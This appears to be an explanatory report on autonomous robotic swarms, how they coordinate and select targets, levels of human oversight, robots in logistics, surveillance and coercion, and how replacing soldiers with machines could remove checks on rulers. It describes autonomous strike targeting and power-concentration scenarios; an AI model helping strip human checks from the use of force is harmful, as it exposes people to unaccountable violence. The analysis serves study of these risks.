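# Autonomous robotic swarms, the concentration of power and the limits of human oversight

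## What is a robotic swarm, and what does it mean for people to oversee one?

A robotic swarm is a group of robots that receives its goals as a group and uses software to divide the work among its members. The robots can be aircraft, ground vehicles or boats, and their work can range from carrying medicine to dropping bombs. Armed forces want swarms largely because drones take so many people to run. Small quadcopters now cause most of the battlefield casualties in Ukraine, yet even the smallest can need up to six people to control and maintain, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*.

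Those people have a political role as well as a technical one. A ruler who wants to use force has always needed many soldiers, drivers, clerks and police officers to cooperate, and some of them could refuse. If software lets a handful of people do the work of thousands, the ruler needs the consent of far fewer. It is hard to say whether that would let a small group take or keep control of a state, and loose vocabulary makes it harder. Tan (2026) warns in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The term "oversight" is at least as vague.

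### Remote control, automation and autonomy

Under remote control, a person directs each of the machine's movements. The pilot of a first-person-view drone, for example, wears goggles that show live video from its camera and steers the drone into a target such as a truck.

Automation means a machine follows fixed instructions without anyone steering it. A drone on a pre-programmed route flies to its coordinates and releases its load there, even if the target truck has driven off and a bus is now parked in the same spot.

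An autonomous machine chooses among possible actions based on what its sensors detect. An autonomous drone could search for the truck, find it two streets away and change course. The line between automation and autonomy is blurry, and most real systems mix all three kinds of control. For example, a pilot may fly a drone by hand for ten kilometres and let software handle the last few hundred metres.

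An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person (roughly the wording of the Pentagon's directive on the subject). Even a fairly simple weapon can meet this definition. Israel's Harpy, a drone that homes in on radar transmissions and crashes into their source, has met it since the 1990s.

### When a lot of drones is a swarm

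A hundred drones flown by a hundred pilots are not a swarm. On 13 March 2026, Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones over a narrow front, and The Straits Times suggests that swarms may have played a role. The number alone can't confirm this, since 400 pilots could have flown that many drones individually.

A better test is who divides up the work. In one trial the British Army flew two systems. With the first, an operator gave four drones their missions individually, by hand, on a tablet. With the second, an operator tasked six drones that flew autonomous missions. The Army files both under swarming, but in the first case the operator was doing the dividing, so on the definition used here those four drones were not a swarm. Counting pilots can mislead in the other direction too. Janes reported on a British demonstration of drones working together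 in which every aircraft had its own human pilot, purely as a safety requirement for the day. (How many robots one person can direct well, known as the fan-out, is a separate problem.)

Swarms vary in sophistication. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, in service for more than 20 years, uses a very simple form of coordination. In a salvo, the first missile goes for the highest-priority target, the second for the next, and so on. Nemyx, a program from the American company Auterion, is at the sophisticated end. Drones running it communicate with one another and attack in priority order after an operator has selected the target.

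This range probably explains why informed people disagree about whether swarms exist yet. *Stop operating drones. Start commanding swarms* (2026), from the arms maker BAE Systems, says swarms are "a long way from being deployed in reality", while *Drone Swarms Go to War* describes them as routine on the battlefield in Ukraine, where squads of drones decide among themselves which attacks first. Both can be right. The software company Swarmer had its first reported combat success with one scout drone and two bombers under a single operator, and it has tested groups of up to 25. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away.

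### How a swarm coordinates

The simplest ingredient of a swarm is a set of local movement rules. Craig Reynolds's 1987 computer model of flocking birds used three: steer away from neighbours that are too close, match the speed and heading of those nearby, and move towards the middle of the local group. Nothing in the model plans the flock's shape. A drone flock built this way has no leader to shoot down, and when one drone drops out, the others close the gap.

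Flocking keeps a group together, but to get work done the robots also need to exchange messages about where they are, what they have seen and which job they have taken. They usually do this over a mesh network, in which each robot passes on its neighbours' messages. If every robot must talk to every other, the number of links grows much faster than the number of robots. Ten robots need 45 links, and 100 need 4,950. If each of the 100 talks only to its six nearest neighbours, they need about 300. Those Ukrainian analysts expect a wait in large part because these networks are hard to scale.

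The third ingredient is a way to share out tasks, and a common one is an auction. Software announces a job, each robot works out what the job would cost it, and the lowest bid wins. Take three ground robots, A, B and C, and three villages that need medicine. Each robot carries enough for two villages. The robots bid in kilometres by road:

| | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 2 | 5 | 9 |
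| Robot B | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Robot C | 8 | 7 | 3 |

A wins North, B wins East and C wins South, for a total of 8 km. Then B breaks an axle just after setting off. Every robot sends a "still working" signal, called a heartbeat, every few seconds, and B's stops. After an agreed period of silence, the other two treat East as unassigned and bid again, counting the distance from where their current jobs will leave them. North to East is 4 km and South to East is 5 km, so A wins. It delivers to North and then drives on to East. A and C cover 9 km between them, and every village gets its medicine without anyone having to notice that B had failed.

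A person supplied the list of villages and a programmer decided that the shortest trip would win, but nobody decided that A should go to East. If the bids had also counted the risk of ambush, C might have gone there instead.

The same arithmetic works if the villages are targets. Lorenz Meier, who runs Auterion, says that when a Nemyx swarm loses one drone, another takes over its target automatically. The same failures can occur too. Suppose B's axle is fine and only its radio has died. A still sets out for East, and two robots arrive. If they carry warheads instead of medicine, the result is a second strike on a place already hit rather than a wasted trip. Russia's V2U attack drones have a similar problem. They keep their order by sight, using wings of different colours, and a drone that loses sight of the one ahead can move up out of turn and take its followers with it.

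Some designs centralize the planning. Flaherty's *Swarm control* describes software from the company Scout AI that turns a plain-language objective into coordinated actions for a ground vehicle and several aircraft. A supervisor may find this easier to follow because there is one plan to inspect, but an enemy could also disrupt the swarm by attacking the central planner.

### In, on and out of the loop

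The "loop" is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system takes each action only after a person approves it. A human on the loop watches while the system acts by itself, and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and no one can intervene.

These labels describe individual decisions better than whole machines. Drones in Pasika, a Ukrainian system, fly autonomously to an area and circle there, in radio contact with each other, until the operator tells them to strike targets the operator has identified. Auterion (2026) tested a similar division of control on 13 January 2026 at Camp Blanding, Florida, where three drones destroyed three targets at once. The single operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*.

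The public seems to care where this line falls. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, who rated six military uses of AI that differed in lethality and in how much the machine decided. Support fell as automation rose, and fully autonomous lethal force came last in every country. The paper also argues that it isn't enough for a human to be formally in the loop, and that this person must understand what the system is doing, follow it in real time, be able to step in, and answer for the outcome. By that standard, clicking "approve" on a screen one can't interpret doesn't count as oversight.

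### A test in Sweden

In January 2026 a drone in Sweden went through the whole sequence from search to strike by itself. BAE Systems Bofors, a Swedish arms maker, was using its Winter Demo to show ALMA, a concept for a cheap loitering munition (a drone that circles while it looks for something to attack). Scaleout Systems, a start-up from Uppsala, supplied the AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano to independently pick*, the drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest of the targets it found, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took under 320 seconds, and all the computing happened on board.

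People made these decisions:

- They set the mission's parameters, including what made one target more valuable than another.
- They drew the map on which the drone relied, a point that Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, puts in the headline.
- They pressed the button that started the system.
- They kept a pilot in reserve, who could have taken over and didn't.

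The drone made these:

- It determined which objects in its camera's view were potential targets, and where they stood on the ground.
- It ranked them and chose one.
- It flew to that target and released the explosive.

So this was an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop. TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* describes it the same way: the operator could still intervene, but the aircraft finished the job alone. It was a single drone, so we can learn something about autonomy from it but little about swarms.

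The developer has explained how this kind of drone chooses. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) covers a demonstration at Karlskoga that Tom's Hardware treats as separate from the January one, with a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle as the target types. A small vision model labels what the camera sees, 30 times a second. The drone then estimates distance from apparent size, using the geometry of a pinhole camera:

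distance = focal length × real height ÷ height in the image

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a launcher 3 metres tall that appears 15 pixels tall in the image is 200 metres away. The drone can estimate this distance without a range-finder, but it has to identify the object correctly. If the object is really a van 2 metres tall, it is 133 metres away, and the drone has got both the object and its location wrong. Scaleout averages the estimates over many frames, giving more weight to confident ones, and reports a final estimate within 1 to 2 metres of the true position. Averaging reduces random jitter but does much less to correct a mistake repeated in every frame.

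Next, a weighted formula scores each detection by criteria that people configure for the mission, and the drone pursues the one with the highest score. If the target disappears, the drone flies to its last known position and keeps searching. If something with a higher score comes into view, the drone can switch to it without human approval.

The people who configured the formula made only part of the choice of what to attack. Suppose the score is value times confidence, with a radar vehicle worth 10 and a truck worth 4. A shape that the drone takes for a radar vehicle with 50% confidence scores 5, while a truck that it identifies with 95% confidence scores 3.8, so the drone attacks the object it is less sure about. Each number came from a person or from a model that people trained, but nobody considered that shape that day and decided to bomb it.

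The pilot in reserve was there for such cases. In January there was one pilot for one drone, with about two minutes between the end of the search and the end of the mission. The arrangement also depends on a radio link, while Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* advertises autonomy without "continuous radio links" as a selling point. When the link fails, the human goes from being on the loop to being out of it, and the drone stores what it has seen and sends it later.

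All of this comes from a demonstration, and largely from a company with a product to sell. When Tom's Hardware published its article, no NATO purchase or combat use had followed. Stefan Löfström, marketing director at Bofors, told Nordic Defence Sector that ALMA was a concept under development with start-ups, and that safety processes must be in place before the Swedish forces receive such systems. In the Karlskoga test, the software ran on a circuit board that hobbyists can buy, so scarce hardware is unlikely to limit use of the technique.

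### Two kinds of oversight

The discussion of the loop so far concerns operational oversight, which is the ability of operators and commanders to understand, direct and stop the machines. Armies work hard on it. The British Army's *Strength in swarms*, about a 2026 experiment in which British, American and Australian forces shared drone data, ranks keeping humans in control among the trickiest problems with autonomous systems.

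Political oversight is the ability of legislatures, courts, officials, soldiers and citizens to check whoever commands the machines. It can be missing even when operational oversight is perfect. For example, a president who has closed parliament and dismissed the judges could use drones to kill the organisers of a general strike and still oversee every attack closely. Before approving each one, he would carefully review live video, the target's name and an accurate estimate of who else would die. The drones would fire only with his approval, stop whenever he told them to, and never hit the wrong person.

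He is a human in the loop in the fullest sense, and is better informed than most commanders have ever been. He meets the first three of the four conditions that Jungherr and colleagues set out. He fails the last, answering for the outcome, because nobody else has the power to demand an answer from him. More reliable drones or a clearer screen would make him more effective, but wouldn't give anyone that power.

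The reverse can also happen. A parliament might have full legal authority over a swarm, with hearings, budgets and a court that enforces its rulings, while the operators can't stop the swarm in time. Better engineering would help that parliament but not the strike organisers.

Three more terms describe what can happen to a state when political oversight fails. Power concentration is a shift of control over a state or society to one person or a small group whom others can no longer check. A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group, by force or the threat of it. Backsliding is the gradual removal of checks on power by a leader who already holds office. The president at his screen could have reached his position through either a coup or backsliding.

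## What can robotic forces do in logistics, surveillance and coercion?

A president who kills strike organisers with drones also needs people or machines to supply his forces, find the organisers, and stay in the streets afterwards so that the strike doesn't start again. Machines are taking over these jobs at very different speeds. On parts of the Ukrainian front, robots already carry most of the supplies, and drones kill large numbers of people. Arresting people and controlling a city are still almost entirely human work.

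### Logistics

Ukrainian troops sent ground robots on 31,398 missions in October 2026 (about one every 85 seconds), up from 7,511 in January, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Most were supply runs, and a typical load is 200 to 300 kg, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Machines instead of people* (2026).

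If every October mission had carried 250 kg, the total would have been about 250 tonnes a day. About a dozen large lorries could move that much if they could reach the front, but Russian drones watch the roads. Vehicles often cannot get closer than 10 to 20 km to the most forward positions, according to The Kyiv Independent's *In Ukraine’s drone-dominated battlefield, critically wounded face slim chance to survive* (2026). Without robots, supplies go from lorries to pickups, then to motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and soldiers finally carry them on their backs. Ground robots replace people on the last and most dangerous stretch (Bidochko, *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, 2026).

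Robots also bring back the wounded, and commanders can keep sending them on routes too dangerous for repeated trips by ambulance crews. One Ukrainian soldier was stuck near Russian positions for 33 days. His side lost six robots trying to retrieve him before a seventh completed a 64 km mission and brought him out alive. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot spent 12 hours retrieving a casualty from about 12 km away. A drone hit the robot and it briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived.

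Some Ukrainian units use robots far more than others. The 3rd Assault Brigade says robots now carry out all its evacuations of wounded and dead, but across the whole force they account for at most 0.3% of medical evacuations, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026). Small Wars Journal puts robots' share of front-line logistics at roughly 80%. That figure is hard to reconcile with the many units that had no ground robots early in 2026, or with Bidochko's report that heavy aerial drones bring almost all the food, water and ammunition to some positions.

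The official statistics also deserve some caution. Units log successful missions in a software system called Delta and earn points that buy equipment, which gives them a reason to overstate their results. General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, credited ground robots with carrying 300 tonnes of cargo, according to ArmyInform's *77000 targets struck and 300000 kg of cargo on the ground* (2025). The 3rd Assault Brigade alone reports carrying 300 tons a month by January 2026, though the two figures may count different things.

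The upward trend is easier to believe because purchases rose too. Ukraine went from one-off experiments to thousands of ground robots in two years, according to Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*. *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026) reports that the government had already contracted for more than 22,000 in 2026, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025. Russia uses them too. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but a separate Ukrainian tally going back to 2022 comes to only 3,213 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*).

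People still do a lot of this work. Someone usually steers the robot over a video link. One unit reported 18 trips in a month with a single robot, which moved for 88.5 hours, or about five hours a trip, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. Others load the robots, plan routes, charge batteries and mend tracks. The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine’s ‘Future Force’ Interview Series* treats training as equal in importance to hardware, since a larger fleet needs more operators, technicians and planners. War on the Rocks reports that the number of Ukrainian units with ground robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and May 2026. By mid-year, seven private schools were officially certified to train operators.

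Driving may be the first of these jobs to be automated. In November 2026 UA.News reported that soldiers of the Lava regiment had sent a robot nearly 20 km on a combat mission with nobody steering. They had first scanned the route with a laser and built a 3D model of it, so the task was closer to following a known road than to crossing unfamiliar ground. Autonomous driving still frees the operator to watch for mines and enemy drones, and the robot can keep going if the radio link drops.

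The US Army has tested convoys in which soldiers drive the first lorry and driverless ones follow it, and in 2024 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit hired companies to fit existing Army lorries with self-driving equipment. Luber and Navas (2025), in *The Road Ahead Is Unmanned*, argue that autonomous ground vehicles could redefine American military logistics. These plans cover both the last few kilometres to the front and the long haul behind it, where most of the tonnage moves. As of 2026, the vehicles have been tested much less in war than Ukraine's small carriers.

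So far robotic supply hasn't obviously centralised control. Officers in Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps told interviewers that ground robots cut paperwork and let junior officers decide how to carry out a commander's intent. The robots also gave officers a shared live picture of the battle, which a general could use to take those decisions back.

### Surveillance

In 2018 the police in Chula Vista, California, began sending drones to emergency calls. A pilot launches the drone from a rooftop, and it often arrives before the patrol car. Officers watch its video on their phones on the way. Sometimes the pilot can see that nothing is wrong and nobody needs to go. Many American police departments have since copied the scheme, known as "drone as first responder", and in 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration began granting the necessary permission much faster.

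Border agencies use drones and automated towers to watch large areas. US Customs and Border Protection has flown unarmed Predator drones since the mid-2000s and had installed some 300 automated towers by 2024. Each tower scans with radar and cameras. Its software distinguishes people and vehicles from animals and bushes and alerts an agent, who decides whether to send anyone. Agencies can also use border equipment inland. In June 2025, Customs and Border Protection flew Predators over Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids.

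China also plans to use robots at its border crossings. In November 2025 the Chinese company UBTech announced a 264 million yuan contract to supply humanoid robots to a centre in Guangxi, on the Vietnamese border. The robots' proposed jobs included guiding travellers and helping with inspections, which are very different from patrolling a border.

Four-legged robots are more established. According to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), manufacturers made about 81,000 in 2025, and inspection, security and surveillance drove demand. The cheapest now cost about $1,600.

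A camera on a drone or walking robot can show that someone in a red jacket crossed a square at noon, but police need to combine the footage with other data to learn who it was. Baltimore tried this in 2020 with piloted aircraft that photographed most of the city once a second. Each person appeared as a dot, which analysts followed backwards and forwards in time from a crime scene until it passed a street camera or number-plate reader that could supply a face or registration number. A federal appeals court ruled against the programme in 2021. A fleet of drones could take the same pictures without pilots in the air, and software could follow the dots.

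In early 2018, police at the main railway station in Zhengzhou, China, wore glasses with a camera connected to a face database. State media credited the glasses with catching seven suspects and 26 people with false papers. The authorities went much further in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs. In 2019, Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app used there and described the system behind it, which pools data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officials' home visits and flags people for investigation.

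The Xinjiang system also shows how much human labour it can take to act on surveillance. In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked police bulletin covering one week in June 2017. The system's software had flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, and officials had sent 15,683 of them to what the bulletin called education and training. People still had to find, seize, transport and guard those who were sent.

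People also have to check the matches. Suppose drones scan 100,000 faces a day in a city, ten of which belong to wanted people. The software recognises nine of the ten and wrongly matches one in every 1,000 of the others. (These numbers are invented but plausible.) The police get 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. Unless someone checks the alerts, the police will stop about 100 innocent people a day. That would embarrass a democratic police force, but a ruler who wants everyone to feel watched might not mind, and would then need fewer people to check.

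A system in which many drones automatically followed named people around a city, handing over to one another, would combine technologies that already exist separately. There is little public evidence that any police force routinely uses such a system.

### Coercion

Coercion can mean killing people, frightening them out of doing something, taking them prisoner, or controlling a place for weeks. A machine that is good at one of these tasks can be useless for another.

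Killing is the most advanced use of robotic forces. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said that Ukrainian drones struck 77,000 targets in October 2025. This is Ukraine's own count, and targets can be vehicles as well as people. The strikes also took a great many drones. Small Wars Journal estimates that 16,000 to 17,000 small drones fly each day in the war, and that 80 to 90% of them don't complete their missions because they crash, malfunction, or are shot down or jammed.

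Armed ground robots are much rarer, and combat makes up only 2% of ground robots' tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade. But soldiers keep finding new uses for armed ones. In July 2026 a Ukrainian robot boat carried a ground robot to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit on the Black Sea, where it drove ashore and engaged targets with a machine gun and AI-assisted aiming. C4ISRNET's *Near Russian border NATO grapples with ground robots in combat* (2026) reports that during a NATO exercise in Latvia in May 2026, an attacking force with ground robots surprised defenders who had only aerial drones.

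Deterrence depends on what people expect a machine to do. Roads behind the Ukrainian front are empty, for example, because drivers avoid places where a drone would probably find them. Machines can also deter people with less lethal weapons. In 2022 the Israeli army set up guns at a Palestinian refugee camp and in Hebron that fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. A soldier aims them remotely from a safe distance.

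A machine can also frighten people into surrendering. In 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade attacked a Russian dugout with ground robots carrying explosives. According to the brigade's account, quoted in Defense One (2026), one robot had wrecked the position and another was approaching when the surviving Russians surrendered. Aerial drones then led them to Ukrainian lines. The brigade said it had used no infantry and suffered no losses.

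The drones captured the Russians with no troops on the spot, but the conditions were special. The Russians faced a believable threat of being blown up within moments, they wanted to live, and they could walk to people who would search, feed and guard them. If they had sat down halfway and refused to move, the drones could have killed them or left them there, but could not have arrested them.

Machines can help with other parts of detention. The Ukrainian special operations unit Artan has used ground robots to transport captured Russians, according to London Business News' *The machines taking the bullets* (2026). In Lubbock, Texas, in September 2024, a police robot put tear gas into the motel room of an armed man who had barricaded himself inside. When he crawled out, it drove onto him and pinned him until officers took over. Handcuffing a resisting person without breaking their arm and searching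 a family's flat are far more delicate jobs, and no robot in regular police use does either.

A robot can hold ground if it is defending a trench. One Ukrainian robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position for about 45 days. Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the 3rd Army Corps, has predicted that units using ground robots could manage with up to 30% fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80% fewer. His corps is one of the main users of these robots, so he is not a neutral source.

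Controlling a city is harder than defending a trench. When a robot defends a trench, its operator can treat almost anyone who approaches from the front as an enemy. On a street corner, a force has to let the baker and the ambulance through, stop the man with the petrol bomb, and decide what to do about 200 teenagers who are only shouting. A robot with a machine gun could empty the street, but reopening it while keeping control takes judgement about hundreds of people, and often someone who can talk to them.

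### Armed police robots

In July 2016, police in Dallas used a robot to kill a man who had shot dead five officers and was holding out in a college building. After hours of negotiation, they put about half a kilogram of explosive on the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove the robot close to him and detonated the explosive. It was apparently the first time American police had used a robot to kill someone.

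In 2022, San Francisco's police sought permission to use their bomb-disposal and reconnaissance robots for deadly force when people's lives were in imminent danger and no other option would do. Supporters had in mind situations such as a mass shooting, with the robot carrying explosives rather than a gun. Opponents said the policy would further militarise a force that already used too much violence against poor and minority residents. The Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, approved the policy by 8 votes to 3 on 29 November. After protests, the board reversed its decision a week later and sent the question back to committee.

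People controlled all these robots remotely, so a human was plainly in the loop. The dispute was about the effects of distance. An officer who breaks down a door may shoot because he fears for his own life, but one at a screen two streets away can't give that reason. Distance could therefore save lives, since the officer can afford to wait, talk, and lose a robot. It could also lead to more deaths by making killing easier and safer for the police. The Dallas case is consistent with either view. Police had negotiated for hours and faced a man who had killed five of their colleagues, but the robot could perhaps have carried something other than a bomb.

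Manufacturers have set their own limits on arming robots, with mixed results. In June 2022 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced a Taser-armed drone for use against school shooters. Most of its ethics board resigned, and it paused the project. That October six robot makers, including America's Boston Dynamics and China's Unitree, pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots. Unitree makes about 40% of the world's four-legged robots, by Denain and Rivière's estimate. But the pledge covers only what the companies themselves do, and a customer can still attach a gun. In May 2024 Chinese soldiers used a robot dog carrying a rifle in an exercise in Cambodia.

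Since then the trend has been towards weapons meant not to kill. By 2025 a Texan company, Campus Guardian Angel, was offering schools drones that carried pepper spray and could be flown at a gunman by remote pilots. In Wenzhou, in eastern China, police have patrolled alongside a spherical robot whose maker advertises net guns and tear gas. Such weapons might be more useful than guns to a ruler who wants to break up a demonstration, because using them causes less outrage.

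### How many people would a robotic garrison need?

A common rule of thumb is that restoring order takes 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants. It goes back to *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan, 1995), which compared past operations by the number of soldiers and police per inhabitant. Quinlivan reasoned that such a force spends most of its effort protecting and controlling ordinary people, so its size should depend much more on the population than on the number of rebels.

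The figure of 20 per 1,000 people comes from two British campaigns. Malaya in 1952 had more than 111,000 troops and full-time police for 5.5 million people, and Northern Ireland had about 32,000 for 1.6 million. Other ratios were much lower, at 5.7 for India's campaign in Punjab, 6.6 for the American intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965, and about 2.3 for everyday policing in the United States. Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and didn't claim that enough troops guaranteed success.

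Critics think even that goes too far. McGrath's *Troop Density*, a study of seven operations, finds questionable assumptions behind the number. The Dupuy Institute analysed 83 conflicts since the Second World War and found that results closely followed the ratio of government forces to insurgents, which Quinlivan played down. Governments with more than ten times as many fighters nearly always won. At that ratio, a government facing 500 armed rebels in a city of a million would need 5,000 troops, a quarter of what the rule of thumb suggests. The required number also depends on the strategy. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* concludes that foreign forces trying to win people over need fewer troops per inhabitant than those relying on coercion.

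With those doubts in mind, take a city of one million people. At 20 per 1,000 it needs 20,000 security personnel. Now suppose that 20,000 robots could fill all those posts, with one operator for every 10 robots and one technician for every 20:

people needed = 20,000 ÷ 10 + 20,000 ÷ 20 = 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000

That is a cut of 85%. The ratios are assumptions, and the answer changes a lot with them:

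| Robots per operator | Robots per technician | Operators | Technicians | Total people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 21,000 |
| 2 | 20 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| 10 | 20 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| 50 | 20 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| 50 | 100 | 400 | 200 | 600 |

Using one operator per robot would not reduce the number of people needed. If each robot needed six people, as some small military drones do today, the garrison of 20,000 robots would need 120,000 people. Better autonomy can reduce staffing, but not by much once most of the staff are doing repairs. With one technician per 20 robots, the garrison would still need at least 1,000 people, however good the software is.

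The share of posts that robots can fill matters even more. If they could fill 80%, the force would still need 6,400 people, with 4,000 in ordinary posts and 2,400 running the robots. At 30%, it would need 14,900. Those percentages follow Biletskyi's forecasts, which are about infantry in trenches. The share is probably far lower for policing a city in 2026.

A person who works 40 hours a week is on duty less than a quarter of the time, so a force of 20,000 people has fewer than 5,000 on the streets at any moment. If robots could each work half the time, about 9,500 of them would give the same coverage. They would need about 2,000 operators, working in shifts, and fewer than 500 technicians. A ruler who wanted 20,000 robots active day and night would need about 8,400 operators.

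The calculation also excludes people who work away from the robots, such as those who keep the power stations, data network and factories running. A human garrison depends on many of these people too. A robotic force would also depend on suppliers of motors, chips and batteries, although a ruler could stockpile those parts, which he can't do with soldiers' goodwill.

It would be possible to buy 20,000 four-legged robots, about a quarter of world production in 2025. The same order for humanoids would exceed that year's entire output, which Denain and Rivière put at roughly 16,000. Humanoid production was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and buyers mostly wanted the robots for research or marketing.

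### Costs and physical limits

A robot that could do a guard's job might eventually be very cheap to run. Todd estimates in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025) that a humanoid will eventually cost less than $1 an hour, and plausibly less than $0.20. He assumes a $10,000 robot that works around the clock for three years, so the hardware costs about $0.40 an hour. Maintenance roughly doubles that, and electricity adds about $0.03. Running the AI could cost $10 an hour at first, but Todd expects algorithms to become about three times as efficient every year, which would make this cost negligible within six years. With a $2,000 robot, the total would drop to around $0.20.

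At $1 an hour, 20,000 robots working nonstop would cost about $175 million a year, or under $9,000 per post, which is less than a police officer's salary in any rich country. But Todd's estimate is for robots that can replace workers, and humanoids cost about $100,000 each when he wrote. One reader objected in a comment that moving from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years because the joints need such fine tolerances.

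The hourly cost is very different in a war. The Azov Brigade's robots deliver 20 to 25 tons of supplies a month, and its operators say that Russian drones destroy more than ten of the robots each month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s war logistics go robotic in battle zones*. At 250 kg a trip, each robot lasts ten trips at most. If a trip takes five hours and a robot costs roughly $24,000, which the Hoover Institution (2026) gives as the typical price, the hardware alone costs around $500 an hour. This is only a rough guide, because the figures come from different units. Ukraine still finds the cost worth paying because the alternative is to lose soldiers, and because a brigade can buy 77 such robots for the price of one armoured infantry vehicle.

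A ruler using robots against unarmed crowds would lose far fewer of them than armies do in Ukraine. Protesters rarely have attack drones or military jammers, and robots in a city can be charged and repaired nearby. Evidence from Ukraine may therefore understate how long robots would last against civilians. They would also be less useful than that evidence suggests, because robots there mostly carry supplies and blow up targets rather than control crowds.

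Robots in all these roles are limited by battery charge, and armed ones also by ammunition. A spokesperson for the Ukrainian army said there is never enough of either. A robot that keeps watch from a fixed position can last much longer than one that patrols. Cold and mud also limit what robots can do. In one Ukrainian robotic unit, ground robots did up to 80% of supply work in summer, but their share fell to about 50% when the weather worsened and machines ran short. Even indoors, a humanoid needs a reserve of charge so that it doesn't stop in the middle of a task. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* points out that dealing with the ones that do stop becomes a serious nuisance in a fleet of several hundred machines weighing over 100 kg each.

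Reliability is the biggest obstacle for general-purpose robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a November test in which AI models controlled a simulated humanoid through ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice runs per task, then ten scored runs in new rooms. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 scored runs, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, and Astra fitted a part onto a cart every time. But no model got a full load of laundry into a washing machine, and together the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 attempts.

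A robot that can't handle a shirt, which is floppy and awkward to grip, is unlikely to be able to restrain a struggling prisoner. Industrial customers often want machines to work 99.99% of the time, and a failed arrest can do more harm than a stopped production line. Specialised robots do better than general-purpose ones because they have fewer tasks to perform. Epoch AI notes that most industrial robots in use follow scripts or are controlled remotely.

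Progress is fast, so the score of 61 may not stand for long. Performance also depends heavily on how engineers connect the model to the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot. Speed is another problem. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes the original Astra, released in September 2026, pausing for seconds at a time to work out its next movement. The model is also far too large to run on board, so a robot that relies on it needs a data link and the continued cooperation of whoever runs the computers hosting the model.

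## Why would replacing soldiers with machines remove a check on rulers?

If 3,000 people and their robots could hold a city that now takes 20,000 soldiers and police, the ruler would need the cooperation of 17,000 fewer people. Needing that cooperation limits rulers, because they have to pay, persuade or frighten their forces, who sometimes change sides. David Hume wrote in 1741 that a sultan might drive his subjects like animals, but had to lead his own guards like men, by their opinion.

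### The price of loyalty

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues turned this into a formal model called selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of it whose support keeps the leader in office. In a democracy the coalition may be millions of voters, and in a dictatorship a few hundred officers and officials.

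Suppose the state has revenue R, the selectorate has S members and the coalition needs W of them. A challenger could promise to share all the revenue among his own coalition, which gives each member R/W. But a current supporter who defects has only a W/S chance of a place in that coalition. So the expected gain from defecting is:

(R ÷ W) × (W ÷ S) = R ÷ S

The leader has to pay each supporter slightly more than that, or about $1,000 if revenue is $1 billion and the selectorate is one million. A coalition of 20,000 then costs $20 million, and one of 3,000 costs $3 million. A leader who needs few supporters can buy them with private favours, but one who needs many does better to spend on things everyone can use, such as roads and schools.

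The model also implies that a small crew of irreplaceable technicians could have more hold over a ruler than a large army of conscripts. A leader can pay supporters less when they are easy to replace, as almost all of Stalin's were. If only 5,000 people in the country know how to keep the robots running, and the ruler needs 3,000 of them, the ruler's payment to each rises to $200,000, and the total to $600 million.

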